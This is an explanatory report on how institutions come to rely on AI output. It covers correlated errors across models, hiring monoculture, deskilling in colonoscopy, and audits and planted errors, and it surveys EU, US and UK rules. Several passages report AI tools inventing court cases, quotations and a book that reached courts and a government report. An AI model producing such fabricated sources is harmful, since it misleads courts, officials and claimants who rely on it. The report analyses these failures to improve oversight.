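| Highlighted uncertain words | Reduced on the LSAT questions | Possibly increased | One experiment with two tasks |
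| Withheld answers | Reduced | Possibly increased | One experiment with two tasks |
| Deciding first | Probably reduced | Unclear | Older research on simpler AI suggestions |
| Descriptions of where a system fails | Reduced for known failures | Reduced where the system is more accurate | Promising: 225 people in three fields, but no help with undiscovered failures |

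## What goes wrong when institutions depend on AI output?

An institution that depends on AI output can repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions, and its checks may miss the same cases the system gets wrong. Institutions rarely rely on a single judgement. A hospital asks for a second opinion, a senior lawyer reviews a junior's draft, and a job applicant rejected by one firm can apply to another. These safeguards work because different people usually make different mistakes. They work less well when everyone uses similar AI systems, or when each person assumes someone else has already checked.

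### Two checks that fail together

Correlated errors are errors that several models, people or institutions make on the same cases. Suppose an insurer puts every claim through two yes-or-no checks, each wrong 5% of the time. If the checks err independently, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of claims. If the second check repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or ten times as many.

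| | Independent errors | Second check repeats half of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each check | 5% | 5% |
| Both checks wrong | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Checks agree | 90.5% | 95% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.28% | 2.6% |

The insurer can't detect the problem by measuring each check's accuracy, which is 95% either way. The correlated checks also agree more often, so they may look like the better pair.

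Sharing a supplier has a similar effect across institutions. Suppose any triage system has a 5% chance of containing a serious blind spot, and ten hospitals each need one. If they buy ten unrelated systems, there is a 40% chance that at least one hospital has a system with a blind spot, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all buy the same system, there is a 5% chance that all ten do. The expected number of affected hospitals is the same, but if the shared system has a blind spot, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another of the hospitals gets the same wrong answer, and no hospital's results stand out as unusual.

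### How often do models make the same mistake?

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

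Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An institution that buys the two most accurate models may therefore find that their errors overlap more than those of two weaker models would.

The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem a little, because some wrong answers are more tempting and would attract independent thinkers too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. Their models are now old, but a newer test suggests the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

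That study also had 15 models vote. If each were right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so correct answers were often outvoted. The study attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, though some of it may also come from giving the weakest models the same vote as the best.

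Using one model to grade another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. The overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own company.

### When every employer uses the same model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can make a group of employers worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person. Their recruiters are slightly less accurate than a commercial algorithm, but each firm's recruiters overlook different people. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But once both have switched,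 both overlook a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranks too low, and together they may hire worse people than before.

Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using real CVs and job descriptions, which 20 language models rated. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have received no interviews.

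Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them everywhere was correct. Monoculture also had an advantage in the simulation, because applicants who got offers tended to get several and so more often ended up at a firm they liked. Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

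*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also fairly optimistic. It puts a mathematical limit on how much a hiring market can lose when employers follow common advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. But overall welfare is a total, so it can stay high even when every employer rejects the same few people. And while some applicants in a hiring market benefit from extra offers, nobody benefits in a similar way from a hospital's blind spot.

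### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best record of AI errors getting past institutional checks, because judges write down what happened. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Some of the increase may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the list omits inventions that courts didn't notice.

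Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis in which about 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Lawyers' failures are more informative because lawyers have people to check their work, which those representing themselves often don't.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which Charlotin notes ChatGPT had also written. Asking for the full text is normally an excellent way to check a citation, but here ChatGPT had produced both the citations and the texts, so they were almost bound to agree.

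More people handled the false citations in a British case from 2026. Two people were appealing against extradition to Romania, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which opposed them, cited two cases that did not exist. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) traces how the citations reached the court. They first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition. The lawyer reviewing that document did not properly check it, according to the judgment quoted in the Law Gazette. A junior barrister then repeated the citations in another document. The court had both citations before it when it decided whether to let the appeals go ahead, and again nobody noticed the error. The citations had disappeared from the CPS's argument by February, without explanation. Mr Justice Sweeting dismissed the appeals in July in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*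 (2026) and accepted that the false citations had not affected the result.

Suppose each of four readers would miss a false citation 20% of the time. It would get past all four only 0.16% of the time if they each checked it independently, but 20% of the time if the last three assumed the first had checked it. People were assuming that someone else had checked long before chatbots existed. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* describes an American appeals court's notice about accuracy that cited the wrong rule, an error that a law firm and another judge then repeated. There is no evidence that AI caused that error, but AI can produce many more false citations for people to repeat in the same way.

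After one of its lawyers used AI and cited non-existent cases, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reviewed 78 other cases linked to that lawyer. It found no concerns and thought the mistake was unlikely to happen again, as Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*. Within months it had to admit that another prosecutor had cited a non-existent case, probably taken from an AI summary in a web search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court*. The CPS already required human review of AI output. Its review of past cases had covered one lawyer's work, although any of its lawyers could have made the same mistake.

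Correcting an AI error can leave other errors in place. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named the wrong parties and quoted words that were not in the law at issue. A clerk had drafted it with the AI tool Perplexity. The judge later wrote that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that this one had been issued too early (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, 2025). He replaced the order, but the replacement still cited a case that did not exist. This came to light more than a year after the original order, during argument before the appeals court, according to the ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The appeals court cancelled his later injunction and gave the case to another judge (Dechert, *AI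 Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026).

Specialist software does not necessarily solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though the tools search real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who uses such a tool to check a chatbot still has to read the cited case.

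### A consultancy report and a sepsis alarm

Deloitte was supposed to check the report it wrote for the Australian government in 2025, and the employment department, which paid about A$440,000 for it, could have checked it before publication. That October, the Associated Press reported that errors in the report came to light because of Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. He saw a book attributed to a colleague, had never heard of it, and realised that it did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but finding that some of the evidence was invented gives readers good reason to ask how much the recommendations depended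 on evidence at all.

An older case involves a model that gave alerts instead of writing text. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplied American hospitals with the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on a test of the model across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. It gave alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis, so staff had good reason to start ignoring them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

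Each hospital needed to test the model on its own patients before staff relied on the alerts. Hospitals that accepted the supplier's figures had no independent evidence of the model's accuracy. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model to depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the order adds little. The 2021 results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the current version is.

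### Was it the model, the data or the implementation?

After a failure, an institution has to decide what to fix. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, complains that public debate confuses bad information with bad systems. His example of bad information is the American missile that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to a database that still listed the school as a military site. A person who consulted that database would have made the same mistake, so a better model would not have helped. His example of a bad system is one that correctly observes fighters using one civilian vehicle, then wrongly infers that every similar vehicle is a target.

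When an AI system makes a mistake that a competent person with the same information would also have made, the institution should check its data first.

Santoro classes the failure of Epic's sepsis model as a case of bad information, because hospital records were incomplete and staff entered results late. The evidence for this is not very strong. Wong and colleagues found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients, and that only 7% of all sepsis patients were people whom the model flagged and doctors had failed to treat promptly. Doctors working with the same records were apparently doing better, although they could also see the patient. Epic also changed what the model relied on, which suggests that the model itself was at fault. Late data may have made things worse, but better records alone would probably not have solved the problem.

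Sometimes AI output is correct and the harm comes from what people do with it. In November 2026, outages hit several large American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to badly installed software patches. AI models had been finding security flaws, possibly all of them real, so quickly that staff were rushing out fixes without fully testing what else they might break.

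The label is open to dispute even here. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that this was a necessary stage, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, rather than a failure of implementation. It is also unclear what output the AI tools gave the people who approved the patches. If it exaggerated the danger, the model's output was partly to blame. These accounts came from officials and executives within days of the outages, so an investigation may reach different conclusions.

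| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The system received false or outdated information | The targeting database in Minab | Better records and regular updates |
| Model | The system drew a wrong conclusion or invented something | Citations of cases that don't exist | Testing, or a different model |
| Implementation | People used the output without adequate checks or preparation | Security patches installed without full testing | More time, staff or authority for checking |

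Many failures belong in more than one row. The CPS said that AI had probably produced the false citations but that the "operative cause" was human error. Either an accurate tool or a careful reader would have prevented the problem. Blaming only the reader is convenient for an institution, because it can then discipline or retrain one person without changing how it uses AI.

### Losing the ability to check

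Checking AI output depends on people who can recognize a right answer, and they may lose that skill if a system does the work for them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of a clinician's existing abilities because automation has reduced their independent practice.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000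 examined.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there was no comparison group. According to the review, the season, a general trend or a change in the kind of patients could explain the drop. A change in patients is a particular worry because, once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from those examined with it.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

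| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results afterwards were about the same as before, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their result is less certain. For the experienced doctors, the data are still consistent with a real fall to about 23%. AI had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much.

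Together, these studies leave open whether a few months of AI use makes doctors worse. They also can't show what happens after ten years of use, or to trainees who have never worked without AI and so have no earlier skill to lose.

If skill does decline, an institution may misread the signs. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and staff review every output.

| | Skilled reviewers | After their skill has faded |
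|---|---|---|
| Share of errors they catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 40 |
| Error rate in the institution's records | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 160 |

Twice as many errors now get through, but the recorded error rate has fallen by two thirds. A manager who sees only the records might conclude that the system has improved and decide to cut the number of reviewers, which would leave even fewer people practising the task.

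To find out what had happened, the manager would need correct answers for a sample of cases, and only someone who can still do the work can provide them. An institution that has lost that ability can hire outsiders, if using the same system has not weakened their skills too. The Australian department was lucky that Rudge knew his field well enough to notice a reference to a book that did not exist.

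## Which practices and rules help institutions rely on AI in proportion to the evidence?

Institutions can keep their reliance on an AI system in proportion to the evidence by testing it on their own cases, widening its role in stages, and checking random samples of its output for as long as they use it. Each practice addresses a known problem, but there seems to be little research comparing institutions that follow them with those that don't. Current rules cover only some of these practices, and the main European duties don't apply until December 2027.

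Suppose a benefits office decides 40,000 claims a year. An officer reads each claimant's file, which may run to dozens of pages, and decides what to pay. The office wants to buy an AI system to summarise the files. If a summary left out a disability or invented a second income, an officer who relied on it might refuse a valid claim.

### Testing on past claims

The supplier's test results come from other organisations' files, so the office needs to run its own test. It could pick 1,500 closed claims at random and ask experienced officers to list the facts that should have decided each one, such as income, household members and health conditions. Comparing the system's summaries with these lists would show what the system omits or invents. The original decisions would be a poor standard for comparison because some were probably wrong. The office should not share the test claims with the supplier,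 which could otherwise tune the system to pass.

Epic's sepsis model did much worse at Michigan Medicine than in Epic's own figures, which shows why local testing matters. This is a single case, and no trial seems to have measured how much harm local testing prevents.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* on agent reliability recommends running each task several times and setting minimum standards before deployment. An office that sets its pass mark only after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever score the system got, especially if it has already promised savings.

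An overall score can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose 2% of claims come from people who care full-time for a relative. A random sample of 1,500 will include only about 30 of them, so the office should add 270 more carers' claims. If the system has no failures among those 300 claims, the upper bound on its failure rate for carers is 1%, instead of the 10% it would be with 30. The office can also test for bias without knowing the correct answers, as Rickman's study of care records did, by changing only the claimant's gender and comparing the two summaries. If it compares 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look worse by chance, so it should retest any group that looks worse on new claims.

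### A trial run beside the old process

Because new claims may differ from old ones, an institution can run a silent trial, in which the system summarises live claims while officers decide them as usual, without seeing the summaries. In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a program that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUROC had been 0.90 in earlier tests but fell to 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. The patients' ages and the format of the images had changed, among other things. After the team corrected these problems, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. The fault could not affect anyone's treatment because the doctors never saw the predictions.

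A silent trial can't show what officers will do with the summaries. To find out, the office could provide summaries for a random half of its claims, then have other officers review decisions from both halves. The reviewers might find that decisions were worse with summaries even though most summaries were accurate, perhaps because officers had stopped opening the files. The Boston Consulting Group experiment shows that such a decline is possible, but no one seems to have published a trial of this kind in a benefits office.

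### Widening the system's role

Once the system passes, the office can let it do more in stages.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence needed first | What an officer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises the file | Past claims and the trial run | Reads every file and decides every claim |
| 2 | Summarises the file | 600 audited claims without a serious error | Decides every claim, and reads the whole file before refusing or cutting a benefit |
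| 3 | Approves simple claims | 3,000 audited claims without a serious error | Decides every refusal, cut and demand for repayment |

Because these records contain no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.5% and 0.1%. The right thresholds depend on how much harm an error would do and how much time and money a check takes. The office starts with approvals because it can usually correct a small overpayment, whereas a claimant who loses their home after a wrong refusal may not get it back.

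Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what can happen without this limit. From 2013, the agency let its software issue fraud findings against claimants without anyone reviewing the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and found that 93% were wrong. By then, the agency had already taken some people's wages and tax refunds. The case is relevant to language models, although the software was not one, because the harm came from letting software take a drastic step without review.

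The Princeton team also recommends stricter standards when a system acts alone than when it assists someone who will review its work. The advice is sensible, but no trial seems to have compared gradual delegation with giving a system its full role at once.

### Random audits

After launch, officers need to learn which AI summaries were wrong. Complaints provide biased feedback because people who lose money may appeal, while few people report being overpaid. The office can instead choose claims at random and have a second officer decide them from the full file, without seeing the summary or the first decision.

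American states already do something similar for food benefits. They re-examine a random sample of cases, and federal staff check some of the reviews. In the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments and underpayments together came to about 11% of benefits. This shows that random audits are practical on a large scale. It also shows that existing processes make mistakes, so the fair way to judge an AI system is to compare it with them.

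If the benefits office audits 2% of its claims, it will review 800 a year. Finding eight serious errors would suggest a rate of 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 2%. An audit of this size has only a 55% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one claim in 1,000. The office would need nearly four years to collect the 3,000 clean audits required for stage 3, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. The office would have to audit about 15 claims a day to finish within a year.

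The main evidence for giving officers the results comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance much better when they learned whether each answer was right. Those participants got feedback immediately. An officer who hears about an error three months later may learn less from it.

### Planted errors

Audits measure the system and the officers together, but the office also needs to know how well its officers catch errors. Airports measure this for baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught the fake.

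Inserting fake targets may also help people stay alert. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, the team reduced the misses by adding short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback.

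The benefits office could add a false statement to the summary of a closed claim, or delete an important fact from it, and put the claim back in an officer's queue. Officers should know that this happens, but not when. Because the claim is closed, a missed error would not affect anyone's payments.

If officers catch a share *s* of the planted errors and also find *r* real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

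*r*/*s*.

This would solve the problem of the manager who saw recorded errors fall from 120 to 40 as reviewers lost their skill. If planted errors had shown that the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the manager would have estimated 200 real errors both times (120/0.6 and 40/0.2).

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. But staff can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and officers may be worse at catching other kinds. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. That is precise enough to show a serious decline, but 100 planted errors among 40,000 claims would hardly change how often officers see an error. Planting 2,000 might keep them more alert, but at ten minutes each it would take over 330 hours a year. No trial seems to have tested planted errors on people who review AI summaries.

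### Model changes and breakdowns

A supplier can change the model without the office knowing, so the contract should require notice of each new version. The office can then rerun its test claims and return to stage 1 if the results are worse. It should keep adding claims from recent audits to the test set, because older claims gradually stop resembling current ones.

Some changes happen without notice, like the infrastructure faults that affected Claude in 2025. The Princeton team recommends retesting at regular intervals to detect silent decline. Suppose the office runs the same 200 claims every week and normally finds four errors, an accuracy of 98%. If accuracy fell to 90%, errors would rise to about 20, and staff would notice. A fall to 97% would add only about two errors, which could pass for normal variation. The evidence for retesting comes from failures like Anthropic's, and there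 seems to be no trial showing how often an office should retest.

The office also needs a way to work without the system. Suppose 20 officers each decide ten claims a day with summaries and six without. During an outage, the office would fall behind by 80 claims a day, or 800 after two working weeks. It should decide in advance which claimants can't wait. Officers also need to stay practiced at reading full files. The audits provide some practice, because the second officer works without a summary. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy studies don't establish how quickly skills fade.

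### What current rules require

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

| Article | Who it applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
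| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |

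These duties might not apply to a tool that only summarises claims, because the Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work and don't profile people. This would be a weakness in the law, since an officer who reads only the summary can't consider anything it leaves out.

Instructions under Article 13 can describe only known or foreseeable risks, so they won't warn the office about an undiscovered blind spot. Article 14 is right to mention automation bias, but awareness of it may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the study by Qazi and colleagues. None of the four articles explicitly requires silent trials, random audits or planted errors.

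Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the stated reason was that technical standards and the bodies that assess products were not ready. A draft European standard on human oversight, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

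White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it may not start on the same date. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applies to every provider and deployer. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

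US federal guidance on how banks should check their models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Three regulators issued the guidance in April 2026 to replace their 2011 version. The announcement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists principles for testing models, comparing their predictions with outcomes and validating products from outside suppliers. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following the guidance. A bank could still choose to apply the same principles to a chatbot. The regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

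Medical regulators put more emphasis on what happens after approval. Since June 2025, rules enforced by Britain's medicines and devices regulator have required manufacturers to follow a written plan for collecting evidence about how each device performs in use. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days. Actively collecting evidence is a better way to find unknown failures than waiting for complaints. But these rules cover software only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so they may not cover a general chatbot that people ask about their health.

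### Does human oversight only shift the blame?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that most require oversight people can't reliably provide, because they often rely on algorithms too much or too little. Green's more serious objection is that oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. The agency and the supplier can then blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

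The benefits office could easily create this situation. If a full file takes 20 minutes to read and managers allow seven minutes per claim, officers can't check the summaries properly, but their names still go on the decisions.

Experienced staff do catch some errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. However, they had other information about each family, and an officer who sees only a summary is much less likely to notice an error.

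Institutions can also plan for reviewers to fail. Johann Laux (2023) agrees that human overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around distrust of them, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold power. European data protection regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

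Green's own proposal is more demanding. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using it is appropriate, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The benefits office could get part of that evidence from a randomised trial run and planted errors. If officers caught only 20% of the planted errors, the office would have to give them more time or narrow the system's role, and it could not honestly present their review as a strong safeguard.

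### How many organisations have such procedures?

Surveys suggest that many organisations lack even basic procedures, though managers' answers can't show how well the procedures work. BSI, the British standards body, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026. Its *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026) gives more figures from the poll, and AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* gives some from the year before.

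IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) summarises a survey, commissioned by IBM, of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey by ISACA, an association for technology professionals, which asked 681 professionals in Europe how quickly organisations could stop an AI system during a security incident.

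| Procedure | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance programme | 38%, up from 24% a year earlier | Mynavi News |
| Process for managing AI incidents | 47%, up from 29% a year earlier | Mynavi News; AI, Data & Analytics Network |
| Continuous monitoring of risks from outside suppliers' AI | 21% | IT-Online |
| Can stop an AI system within half an hour | 21%, while 59% don't know | ISACA |

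The increases BSI reported are encouraging, but the two polls used different samples. BSI and IBM also sell services related to AI governance, so both benefit if companies worry about it.

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. BSI (2026), a collection of governance figures, includes a survey in which only 12% of organisations had policies for human oversight of AI. Yet in an IBM survey of 100 British AI leaders, almost 80% said some tasks in their organisations always required human oversight (ITPro, *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*). In the same IBM survey, 42% said their organisations didn't clearly define or consistently apply limits on AI.

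Having a procedure also doesn't mean an organisation learns from failures. In IBM's larger survey, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached senior leaders in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations had changed their AI policy in response. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* points out that the rest may have responded in other ways, such as by changing software or training staff.

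Everyday checking also seems weak. In a survey of British business leaders covered in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, only 29% said they verified AI output most of the time. Another 36% checked it with a different AI tool, which may make the same mistake.
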